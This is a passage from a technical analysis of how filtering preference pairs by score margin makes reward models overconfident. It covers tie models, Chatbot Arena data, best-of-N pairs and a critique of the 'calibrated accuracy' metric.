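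Filtering does not necessarily cause overconfidence, even when one score sets both the label and the margin. A developer whose judge samples its answers can test for the effect by rating the same pairs many times and counting each pair's wins and losses at several margin thresholds. If the log of the win-loss ratio rises with the threshold, the filter is exaggerating the preference for that pair. A fixed reward model gives the same score on every run, so the developer would instead need outside votes on many similar pairs.

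### A logistic example

For logistic noise the retained log-odds simplify to

$$L(d)=\log\frac{1+e^{\tau+d}}{1+e^{\tau-d}}$$

With a threshold of 2, this gives the following.

| True difference d | True probability | Probability the model learns | Share of judgements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 32% |

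When the target judges would split 55 to 45 on a pair, the reward model forecasts 0.59, a 4-point error that would be easy to miss. The error is small because the filter multiplies the log-odds, which are near zero for a close pair. As pairs become less close, the error grows to 8 points at d = 0.5 and 12 points at d = 1.

The filter is meant to remove close pairs, but in the last column about a quarter of the judgements on a perfectly even pair pass it, because noise alone pushed the marks at least 2 apart. Noisier scores leave more close pairs in the training data, each labelled as a clear win.

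### Filtered pairs as discarded ties

This filter has the same mathematics as an old model of ties. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to judges who may decline to choose. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount their reasoning: a judge whose perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. With a perception threshold η, the model is

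$$P(\text{first wins})=\sigma(d-\eta),\qquad P(\text{second wins})=\sigma(-d-\eta)$$

and ties take the remaining probability. Set η = τ, and these are exactly the probabilities that a score with logistic noise passes the filter in each direction. As Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, explains, symmetric thresholds on a hidden continuous score give the Rao–Kupper model when the noise is logistic and a 1960 model by Glenn and David when it is Gaussian. A developer who filters on such a score is therefore doing the same thing as one who lets judges declare ties and then throws the ties away. In both cases the surviving votes exaggerate the preference.

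Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. He started from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer, including the option to declare a tie. The odds of a win against a loss must then stay at e^d. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives

$$P(\text{first wins})=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}$$

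where ν controls how common ties are. Throw the ties away, and the odds among the remaining votes are e^d for any value of ν. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties costs data but leaves the Bradley–Terry model intact.

The symbol d means something slightly different in the two models. For Davidson, it is the log-odds among judges who chose. For Rao and Kupper, it is the log-odds that would result if every judge had to choose and followed even the faintest impression, which real judges may not do. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that the learned reward difference shrinks if Rao–Kupper judges pick at random when they would rather declare a tie. With a threshold of 2 and d = 1, the same opinions would favour the first response 61 percent of the time if judges pick at random instead of declaring ties, 85 percent if ties are dropped, and 73 percent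 if every judge follows even the faintest impression.

Davidson's exemption also seems narrow. Cattelan notes that Davidson's model is the three-answer case of a family that Agresti (1992) proposed for graded preferences, in which each step up the scale changes the log-odds by the same amount. If judges can report a strong or mild preference in either direction, or a tie, the model's log-odds among strong preferences are twice those among mild ones. For example, if the mild answers split 60/40, the strong ones split 69/31. A developer who keeps only the strong answers therefore exaggerates the preference, even though dropping only the ties would have been harmless.

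### Telling the two models apart

The most direct test is to require the judges who declared a tie to choose. With a threshold of 2 and d = 1, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that they will split about 68/32 if they follow their slight preferences, and that the judges who chose freely will split 85/15. If both groups split the same way, leaving out the ties does no damage.

Tie counts are easier to get but much less informative. If judges tie 20 percent of the time on an even pair, the Rao–Kupper model predicts 9 percent ties on a pair whose decisive votes split 90/10, and Davidson's predicts 13 percent. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both models to 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The average loss per vote was 1.0095 for Rao–Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson.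 With so many votes, even that difference is statistically significant, but both models, with their single tie parameter, fitted the ties badly. Giving each chatbot its own tie parameter reversed the order, with losses of 1.0106 for Rao–Kupper and 1.0077 for Davidson, so the comparison can't settle which model is right.

Ties depend on the question as well as on the answers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined 3,000 Arena comparisons and found that ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. In Davidson's model, it wouldn't matter if ν changed from one prompt to the next, but in the Rao–Kupper model, a larger threshold on easy prompts would stretch the log-odds of the decisive votes more there than elsewhere.

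A third test uses chains of comparisons. Davidson's model makes the log-odds among decisive votes additive, so the results of A and B against shared opponents should predict the result of A against B. Rao–Kupper stretches these log-odds most for close pairs, so two closely matched models should look further apart head to head than their results against distant opponents imply. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 1.8 million Arena votes. For unrelated models, the slope of the direct log-odds on the indirect ones was 0.99, which is almost additive. Among the closest fifth of those pairs, it was 1.08. The difference is in the direction Rao–Kupper predicts, but it is slight, and other departures from the Bradley–Terry model could also cause it.

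A filter on a single noisy score does have a threshold, because the developer sets it. Only the shape of the noise is uncertain, so none of these doubts about human voters apply.

### How ties move the Arena estimates

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, January 2026) measured how often Arena voters declare a tie. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, the median tie rate was 11.4 percent. It rose to 21.1 percent for close pairs, where the winner took at most 60 percent of the decisive votes. Dropping ties therefore removes a larger share of votes when the models are close, as both tie models predict.

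Lee also recalculated the preference margins, meaning the distance of the win rate from one half. The 10th-percentile margin was 0.133 (a win rate of about 63 percent) with ties dropped and 0.105 (60.5 percent) with each tie counted as half a win for each side. Counting ties this way can only shrink the margin, because it multiplies the margin by the share of decisive votes, here 0.133 × (1 − 0.211) = 0.105. The comparison shows how much the treatment of ties matters for close pairs, but not which treatment recovers the right probability. Both margins are also uncertain because there are so few pairs. Lee's main analysis, which also drops ties, puts the same percentile at 0.082, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.186.

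Bakshi and colleagues report much higher tie rates, 35 percent for unrelated models and 44 percent for versions of the same model. Much of the difference probably comes from which votes count as ties, since their main figures include every kind of tie. They also found that, for a given gap in score, votes between versions of one model were more lopsided than votes between unrelated models. The ratio was 1.37 with ties dropped, 1.21 with Davidson's model fitted to all the votes, and 1.19 with ties counted as half-wins.

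If Davidson's model were exactly right, dropping ties and modelling them should give the same estimate in a large sample. For models of different sizes from one generation, the two estimates were close, at 1.26 and 1.23. For versions, the drop to 1.21 is weak evidence against Davidson's model, because the estimate rests on only 17 pairs, has an interval from 1.20 to 1.76, and rises to 1.43 when only plain ties count.

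One explanation that Bakshi and colleagues consider for the higher decisiveness of near-copies is that similar models share most of their quirks, so much of the noise cancels when a voter compares them. If an AI judge's errors cancel in the same way, a filter's fixed threshold lies further out in the tail of the noise for similar responses than for dissimilar ones. With Gaussian noise, a threshold of 2 and a decisiveness ratio of 1.37, the slope at the boundary would rise from 2.2 to 2.7. Many pipelines train on pairs sampled from one language model, which are about as similar as pairs get. It is still unclear whether the Arena result carries over to these pairs, as Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge, because the Arena scores a model across many prompts and a reward model scores one answer to one prompt.

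### When no close pairs remain

In the cases so far, close pairs stayed in the data but their labels were distorted. A filter that computes its margin without using the labels does not distort them, but it can remove the close pairs altogether. If it removes every pair with a true difference below 2 in either direction, the remaining training data contain reliable evidence about splits of 88/12 and wider, but none about closer splits.

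Two reward models can fit the surviving pairs perfectly, with the same training loss, and still disagree on the pairs that were filtered out. For example, one might return Δ = d for every pair, while the other returns Δ = d when d is at least 2 and Δ = 2 when d is between 0 and 2. For a pair that judges would split 55 to 45, the first forecasts 0.55 and the second 0.88.

A real network can't behave quite as oddly as the second model. Because Δ is a difference between two scores, swapping the responses flips its sign, and two identical responses always get a forecast of 0.5. But these properties don't determine how steeply the forecast moves away from 0.5 as the responses begin to differ, which depends on the network's functional form, its regularisation and how long it trains.

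If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the clear pairs are enough to find the weights, and the predictions for close pairs will then be correct. This result depends entirely on linearity. A flexible network is not limited to linear functions, so it can fit the clear pairs in many ways, some of them far too steep near the decision boundary.

Training length matters because filtered labels tend to agree with one another. Butler and Whelan (2004) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that for some sets of comparisons, most simply those where one item never loses, the best-fitting probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. Likewise, if a reward model can rank every pair that survives filtering correctly, longer training keeps enlarging its rewards, and its forecasts for close pairs become more extreme, like all the others. Upsets among honest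 labels limit this growth only if the network doesn't memorise them.

Chen and colleagues measured how training a model without close pairs affects the rewards it gives them. A 7-billion-parameter translation model produced 32 translations of each sentence, which were scored with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They trained the model with DPO, either on about 16,000 clear pairs alone or on those plus a similar number of tied pairs, and examined its implicit rewards on new sentences.

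After training on clear pairs alone, the model gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1, but it was hardly better than chance at picking the translation with the higher BLEURT score. At one setting of DPO's regularisation strength, the reward differences on tied pairs averaged 0.6 in favour of the higher-scoring translation, with a standard deviation of 9.4. A difference of 9.4 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.9999. Adding the tied pairs to the training data cut the standard deviation to 3.2 and moved the probabilities towards 0.5, though the translations got worse.

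This is strong evidence that a model can be badly overconfident about the kind of pair its training data left out. It doesn't show that lost coverage was the cause, though, because BLEURT both chose the pairs and labelled them. It labelled each clear pair as a certain win, with none of the disagreement that would normally limit the reward differences, and the lack of disagreement alone could have inflated those differences everywhere. Separating the two causes would require a model trained only on clear pairs but with labels from many independent judges, including those who disagree with the majority.

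## What filtering does to large reward differences

A filter on a single noisy score multiplies small reward differences but adds a nearly fixed amount to large ones. With logistic noise, the learned log-odds for a reward difference d are $L(d)=\log\frac{1+e^{\tau+d}}{1+e^{\tau-d}}$, where τ is the filter's threshold. When d is well above τ, the numerator is close to $e^{\tau+d}$ and the denominator is close to 1, so L(d) is close to d + τ. Raising the threshold by 1 therefore adds about 1 to the learned log-odds for these pairs.

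### The constant excess

Suppose a judge compares a pair with d = 3 a thousand times. The better response wins about 953 times and loses 47. Filtering with a threshold of 2 keeps about 731 of the wins but only 7 of the losses. The true probability that the better response wins is 0.953, but the reward model learns 0.991, so it predicts that the worse response will win once in 110 comparisons instead of once in 21.

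| True difference d | True chance of a reversal | Chance the model learns | Excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 1 in 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 in 8.4 | 1 in 29 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 110 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 357 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1 in 404 | 1 in 2,929 | 2.0 |

The lower rows would barely affect expected calibration error, because the forecast is 4 percentage points too high at d = 3 and less than half a point too high at d = 6. But at d = 6, the model's estimate of the chance of a reversal is too low by a factor of about seven, and its reward difference is too large by 2.

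The excess levels off because the logistic distribution has exponential tails. However strong the better response is, about 14 percent (e⁻²) of its losses are by 2 points or more, while nearly all its wins are by at least that much. Other kinds of noise behave differently. The results below are for a pair with a true reversal rate of 1 in 21 and a threshold of 2, on the scale used earlier to compare noise shapes.

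| Noise | Chance of a reversal the model learns | Excess log-odds for still larger differences |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 in 110 | levels off at 2 |
| Gaussian | 1 in 380 | keeps growing |
| Laplace | 1 in 51 | levels off at 1 |
| Cauchy | 1 in 25 | shrinks towards 0 |

With Laplace noise, filtering doesn't change the slope at the decision boundary, but it still makes the reward model substantially overconfident when reward differences are large. A developer who tests the filter only on pairs with similar rewards could miss this overconfidence.

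Each comparison adds its own excess, so the effect on other pairs depends on how the comparisons connect. Suppose A beats B with d = 3, B beats C with d = 3, and nobody compares A with C. The two learned differences add up to 9.4, so the model predicts that C will beat A about once in 12,000 comparisons, when the true rate is 1 in 404. Suppose instead that A and B each beat a much weaker C, with d = 6 and d = 4. The two excesses nearly cancel, and the model puts A ahead of B by 2.1, when the true difference is 2.

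### Why surviving margins overstate the preference

Every filter of this kind treats a large margin as evidence of a strong preference. That is reasonable, but the true difference is usually smaller than the margin, because part of a large margin is usually luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a score with independent normal noise. If true differences have mean zero and variance v, and the noise has variance s², then

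$$\mathbb{E}[d\mid m]=m\cdot\frac{v}{v+s^2}$$

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this fraction the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that comes from true quality. If v and s² are both 2, the reliability is one half, so a pair with a margin of 4 has an expected true difference of 2. A developer who read the margin directly as log-odds would forecast a probability of 0.98, but a true difference of 2 corresponds to 0.88.

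A threshold increases the average error in the surviving pairs. In this example, the average winning margin is 1.6 before filtering and 3.05 with a threshold of 2. Half of that margin is noise in both cases, so the average error nearly doubles, from 0.8 to about 1.5.

For an evenly matched pair, the whole margin is noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through the equivalent case of a system that accepts a change to itself whenever a noisy test shows an improvement. If the change lowers performance by e, and the test's error has a standard deviation of e, the test overstates the accepted changes by 1.53e on average. Likewise, an even pair that passes a threshold of one standard deviation has an average margin of 1.53 standard deviations.

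With Gaussian noise, larger margins are still better evidence of which response is preferred. In the example with a reliability of one half, the higher-scoring response is the worse one in 16 percent of pairs with a margin of 2 and in 2 percent of pairs with a margin of 4. A developer who wants correct rankings has good reason to prefer the pairs with the larger margin.

### When the largest margins are the least trustworthy

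That reasoning fails if the scorer occasionally makes very large errors. For example, with v still equal to 2, the scorer's error might have a standard deviation of 1 on 99 percent of pairs and 10 on the rest.

| Margin | Share of pairs with a gross error | Expected true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 1% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9% | 3.0 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.25 |

Ordinary scoring errors almost never produce a margin of 8, so a pair with that margin is almost certainly the result of an unusually large scoring error. A threshold of 8 would therefore select mostly mis-scored pairs.

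Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of the selected cases returns to the average of all cases as the score threshold rises. For pairs in random order that average is zero, so the labels with the largest margins would be no better than coin flips. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit. Logistic noise has an exponential tail, so neither theorem covers it. With logistic noise and normally distributed true differences of variance v, the expected true difference levels off at v as the margin grows.

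Statisticians found the same effect much earlier in work on outliers. *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) credits Dawid (1973) with giving conditions under which an estimate returns to its starting value as an observation becomes more extreme.

The limited evidence suggests that real reward models mostly don't have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. A smaller reward model's scores on random token sequences also looked approximately normal, while Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. Xiao and colleagues likewise approximate the rewards for each prompt as normal, and illustrate the fit with 400 responses to each of two prompts.

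These are distributions of rewards, though, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues' theorem for light tails also requires the error to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice. An AI judge that rates from 0 to 6 can't have heavy tails in the technical sense, but if it sometimes misreads a response completely, those misreadings could still account for a large share of the pairs with a gap of 6.

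Sampling more responses per prompt makes the tail of the reward distribution matter more. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected maximum of n scores grows at most like (log n)^{1/θ}, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 triples log n, so at that rate the expected maximum grows by a factor of 1.7 for a Gaussian tail (θ = 2) and 9 for θ = 0.5.

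### What sets the scale of large differences

As in DPO, a label that agrees with the model's ranking has a gradient of size σ(−Δ), which is close to zero for a confidently ranked pair. A label that contradicts the ranking (a reversal) has a gradient of size σ(Δ). At Δ = 3 these sizes are 0.047 and 0.953, so one reversal balances about 20 agreeing labels. The scale of large differences therefore depends heavily on a small number of reversals, which are the labels a margin filter removes most often.

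If no reversals remain after filtering, every label agrees with one fixed ranking. A model that reproduces this ranking can always lower the loss by scaling up its rewards, so no finite rewards minimise the loss. For ordinary Bradley–Terry data, Butler and Whelan cite Ford's 1957 condition that finite estimates exist only if the items can't be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that linking all the items through comparisons isn't enough to guarantee finite estimates.

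Preference datasets fail Ford's condition, because a response that appears in only one comparison has either never lost or never won. If each response had a score fitted independently of the others' content, nearly every score difference would be infinite. Only conflicting labels on pairs that the network represents similarly keep the differences finite.

Regularisation can limit reward differences when the labels do not. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes a standard remedy, a prior equivalent to giving each item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss. Suppose A has beaten B once, and each also has one win and one loss against a fictitious opponent with a fixed score of 0. The fitted probability that A beats B is then 0.74. With two fictitious wins and two fictitious losses each, it falls to 0.66, even though the real data are still a single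 comparison.

Stopping time has a similar effect. If gradient descent adjusts Δ directly for one pair, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 1 and a label that never changes, Δ is about 4.6 after 100 steps and about 9.2 after 10,000. The forecast chance of a reversal drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 without any new data. Real training is more complicated, but if a reward difference was still growing when training ended, a developer can't infer the strength of the preference from its size.

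Butler and Whelan note that when an iterative fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimates are infinite. Reward model training normally stops after a planned number of steps, so reaching that limit does not alert the developer to infinite estimates.

### Sensitivity to near-certain preferences

Errors in near-certain forecasts can also change the forecasts for close pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study three options, where a model learns the probability that i beats k and the probability that k beats j, and must infer whether i beats j. Because Bradley–Terry log-odds add,

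$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(p_{ik})+\operatorname{logit}(p_{kj})\big)$$

where the logit is the log-odds of a probability. In their example, the training data give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02, which imply that i beats j with probability 0.67. Two models learn the second probability exactly but differ slightly on the first. One learns 0.9801 and the other 0.9999. The first model then gives i a 0.50 chance of beating j, and the second gives it 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96 for the second model, but its own formula gives 0.995.) A probability scale makes the two models look alike, but their log-odds for i against k are 3.9 and 9.2.

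The filter's systematic excess does little harm in this example, because i and j both beat k easily and the two excesses nearly cancel. With logistic noise and a threshold of 2, the inferred probability that i beats j rises only from 0.67 to 0.68. Random error is a bigger problem. In 1,000 judgements of i against k, k would win about 10 times. Filtering reduces the expected number of wins to 1.4, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none. The estimated difference between i and k then depends on one or two labels, or is not finite if k has no wins, and this uncertainty carries over to the comparison of i with j.

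Xu and Kankanhalli looked for this sensitivity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by using DPO to train it on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99 percent of their comparisons, the rate at which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100 percent, and no example compared the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in the data moved the trained models from almost never choosing the first animal over the third to almost always choosing it.

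The experiment supports the mechanism only loosely, because some of the large swings occurred outside the region where the theory predicts high sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the model or optimisation difficulties may have caused them. The algebra doesn't depend on the experiment, though. They conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken the dominant preferences in their models. A large-margin filter makes dominant preferences more common.

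### Best-of-N pairs

Many pipelines create large reward differences through sampling, without an explicit threshold. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best as the chosen response, and the rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, May 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Its theory assumes that the judge always identifies the best response.

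They begin with a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw from the language model. Consider two possible responses, y and y′. The pair appears with y chosen in proportion to P_best(y) × P_base(y′), and with y′ chosen in proportion to P_best(y′) × P_base(y). Here P_base is the language model's own distribution and P_best is the distribution of the best of N samples. Dividing one product by the other gives the odds, and these match a Bradley–Terry model with the reward

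$$r(y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt. This is a special case of a result from their February paper, where Pukdee and colleagues showed that independently drawn chosen and rejected responses always give a log-ratio reward.

Let F be a response's percentile, as a fraction, in the judge's ranking of the language model's responses. When no single response is very likely, the ratio is close to N·F^{N−1}, so the reward is a constant plus (N − 1) log F. The reward increases with F, so it preserves the judge's ranking, but the differences between rewards grow linearly with N. The learned odds that a response at the 90th percentile beats one at the 50th are 1.8^{N−1} to 1.

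| Responses compared | Learned probability, N = 2 | Learned probability, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99th against 90th percentile | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 90th against 50th percentile | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 50th against 10th percentile | 0.83 | 0.99999 |

The judge and the responses are the same in both columns. The probabilities describe the sampling procedure and don't depend on the true reward difference d, so any match with the target judges' preferences would be a coincidence. When N is 8, a fresh draw is better than the best of the eight one time in nine, because each of the nine responses is equally likely to be the best. In those cases the "rejected" response is the better one, and only these reversals keep the learned rewards finite.

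If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N samples, the reward becomes (N − 1) times the log-odds of the percentile. With N = 8, the model gives the median response about a 1 in 4.8 million chance of beating the 90th-percentile response.

In practice, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same set of N, so the chosen response is always the better of the two and no reversals occur. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss then has no finite minimum unless something else bounds the rewards, whether the rejected response is picked at random or is the worst in the set. With bounded rewards, the learned differences approach those of the corresponding independent case as N grows. The squared gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for random rejected responses and exponentially for the worst ones.

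Xiao and colleagues saw a related pattern in DPO training. They tracked training loss for six kinds of pairs and found that best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest loss but not the best language models. They suspect overfitting.

A real judge makes mistakes, which would bring back some reversals and a finite minimum. But mistakes also create margins between equally good responses. *Decision System Engineering* calculates that the highest score among eight equally good responses is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations of noise too high. The lowest is too low by the same amount, so noise alone separates the two by 2.85 standard deviations. Such a pair would pass many margin filters.

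### More samples, fewer middling comparisons

Best-of-N sampling also makes comparisons between mediocre responses exponentially rarer as N grows. The chosen response falls in the lower half of the distribution only if all N samples do, which happens 25 percent of the time for N = 2 and 0.4 percent for N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues prove bounds on connectivity, their measure of how well the training pairs cover the comparisons in a test set. The lower bound shrinks exponentially with N. The upper bound also includes a term that doesn't depend on N, so the bounds allow connectivity to fall very far but don't prove that it always does.

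A larger N thus makes each comparison easier to get right but reduces the variety of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues argue that the wider margins should matter more than the lost coverage when labels are scarce, and less when they are plentiful. They tested this first on synthetic data with 16 items, a known reward function and independently drawn rejected responses. With few training pairs, a larger N gave more accurate rankings. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

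The second test used UltraFeedback prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and treated the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the true rewards. A larger N again helped when there were few pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 set needed half as many generated responses. But a smaller N never overtook a larger one.

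Pukdee and colleagues suggest that coverage mattered less here because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over all possible comparisons. It may also have mattered less because the reward model was a linear layer on a frozen language model, and clear pairs can be enough to determine the weights of a linear function. A reward model with all its weights trained might lose more from the missing comparisons. Both experiments measured only ranking accuracy, so they didn't test whether probabilities are stretched as the theory predicts.

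Under the formula, the learned difference also depends on what else the language model writes. Suppose a better language model moves the two responses from the 90th and 50th percentiles to the 80th and 20th. With N = 8 and independently drawn rejected responses, the learned odds rise from 61 to 1 to about 16,000 to 1, although the two responses and the judge's opinion of them haven't changed. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a way to improve rankings, by adding responses whose quality lies between the ones that matter. On a safety dataset, generating more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while generating more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. This dependence is a drawback for calibration because changing the response generator also changes the scale of the rewards.

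## What experiments show about filtering and calibration

The calculations above predict that filtering on one noisy score leaves the ranking mostly intact but makes the predicted probabilities too extreme. Many published studies compare filtered and unfiltered training, but nearly all measure ranking accuracy or the quality of the language model trained afterwards. One study reports that a measure called "calibrated accuracy" improves with filtering, which seems to contradict the prediction.

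### The Preference Difference study

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons between chatbot responses. They set 40,000 examples aside for reinforcement learning, trained an initial reward model on the rest, and used that model to score its own training pairs. They ranked the pairs by the absolute gap between the two scores, kept the top 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent, and trained a new reward model on each subset. Random subsets of the same sizes served as controls. The 1,000 test pairs were an unfiltered random sample, which is a strength of the design.

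Ranking accuracy on the test pairs hardly changed. Calibrated accuracy rose as the filter became stricter, but it fell as the random subsets got smaller. Lin and colleagues concluded that pairs with small gaps harm the reward model.

They also used the reward models to train language models. GPT-4 compared these models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses on 512 prompts. The table gives the win rates, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

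| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

With 512 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is 2 to 3 points, so the gains of about 10 points for the two larger models are probably not sampling noise. The gains are somewhat inflated, though, because each filtered figure is the best of several subset sizes on the same test. For Mistral, even a random 60 percent of the data beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which suggests that results vary considerably for reasons unrelated to the filter. The win rates are decent evidence that filtering helped the language models, but they don't measure calibration.

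Lin and colleagues report in a footnote that when they kept the pairs with the smallest gaps instead, the new reward models ranked fewer than 50 percent of test pairs correctly. If close pairs were merely uninformative, accuracy should have stayed near 50 percent. Memorisation could explain the shortfall, because the initial model scored the same pairs it was trained on. Memorising a label that contradicts the model's general judgement tends to shrink the gap, so the smallest gaps would belong mostly to pairs with such labels. A filter that drops small gaps would then be selecting pairs partly by their labels.

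### A measure that rises with overconfidence

The formula for calibrated accuracy comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF. Anthropic's researchers plotted how often their reward models ranked a pair correctly against the score difference Δ, along with the curve 1/(1 + e^−Δ), the accuracy a calibrated model would have at each difference. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Accuracy above the curve is as much a calibration error as accuracy below it.

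Lin and colleagues instead averaged 1/(1 + e^−Δ) over the test pairs and treated a higher average as better. They define Δ as the score of the response that the annotator preferred minus the score of the other, so it is negative whenever the model ranks the pair wrongly. Calibrated accuracy is therefore the average probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice.

That average can rise just because the scores are further apart. For example, if a model scores one response 1 point higher than the other in each of 100 hypothetical pairs, and the annotator agrees on 73 of them, the model's forecast of 0.73 is right. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 would raise the forecast, but the annotator would still agree on 73 pairs.

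| Multiplier | Ranking accuracy | Calibrated accuracy | Expected calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The perfectly calibrated model has a calibrated accuracy of 0.61, and the most overconfident model has the highest. As the multiplier grows, calibrated accuracy approaches the ranking accuracy of 0.73, so the two figures match only for a model that makes every forecast with certainty. Overconfidence raises calibrated accuracy for any mix of score differences, provided the model is right more than half the time at each size of difference. Statisticians call such a score improper, because a forecaster can improve it by overstating confidence. Log loss is a proper score and is lowest for the calibrated model.

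Using the absolute value of Δ wouldn't fix the measure. It would then be the model's average confidence, which would still rise with the scale of the scores. Average confidence should equal ranking accuracy in a calibrated model, and it is too high if it exceeds that accuracy.

The filtering effect derived earlier is large enough to produce a rise like this. With logistic noise and a threshold of 2, a true difference of 1 becomes a learned difference of 1.73. In the example, that raises calibrated accuracy from 0.61 to 0.66 and calibration error from 0 to 0.12. A stretched scale would produce Lin and colleagues' result, a higher average with unchanged ranking accuracy, but so could a model that had become better at recognising its own mistakes. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but a reliability diagram from the same 1,000 test pairs could.

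### The argument that close pairs cause error

Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring large gaps. If annotators choose the first response with probability p, the ideal loss for the pair averages the losses for the two possible labels, weighted by p and 1 − p. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so training uses the loss for that label alone. Lin and colleagues calculate the squared difference between the ideal loss and the loss when the label is the preferred response, which for a single pair is

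$$(1-p)^2\,\Delta^2$$

They then write the average over the dataset as the product of the averages of (1 − p)² and Δ². The first factor shrinks as p approaches 1, so they conclude that pairs with strong preferences give less error.

This overlooks the second factor, which grows with the gap. The split into two factors also requires them to be unrelated, but the paper estimates p as σ(Δ), so both depend on Δ. Putting σ(Δ) into the formula gives an error of zero for an evenly split pair, because the loss is then the same whichever label the pair gets. The error is 0.008 at Δ = 0.2, peaks at 0.078 near Δ = 1.3, and falls to 0.020 at Δ = 3, so by the paper's own measure a 55/45 pair (Δ = 0.2) is less of a problem than a 95/5 pair (Δ = 3).

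The calculation also leaves out the cases where the label goes against the majority. With p = 0.73 and Δ = 1, the loss is 0.31 for the likelier label and 1.31 for the other, and the ideal loss is 0.58. The loss on a single label is 0.27 too low 73 percent of the time and 0.73 too high 27 percent of the time, so the errors average to zero. This discrepancy is sampling noise that shrinks as the number of pairs grows, unlike the distortion from filtering on the outcome.

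When p is close to 1, one label is a good substitute for the full distribution of opinion, which is why Direct Nash Optimization filters its pairs. But the goal is an accurate forecast for every pair, and choosing only pairs like these aims for near-certainty instead.

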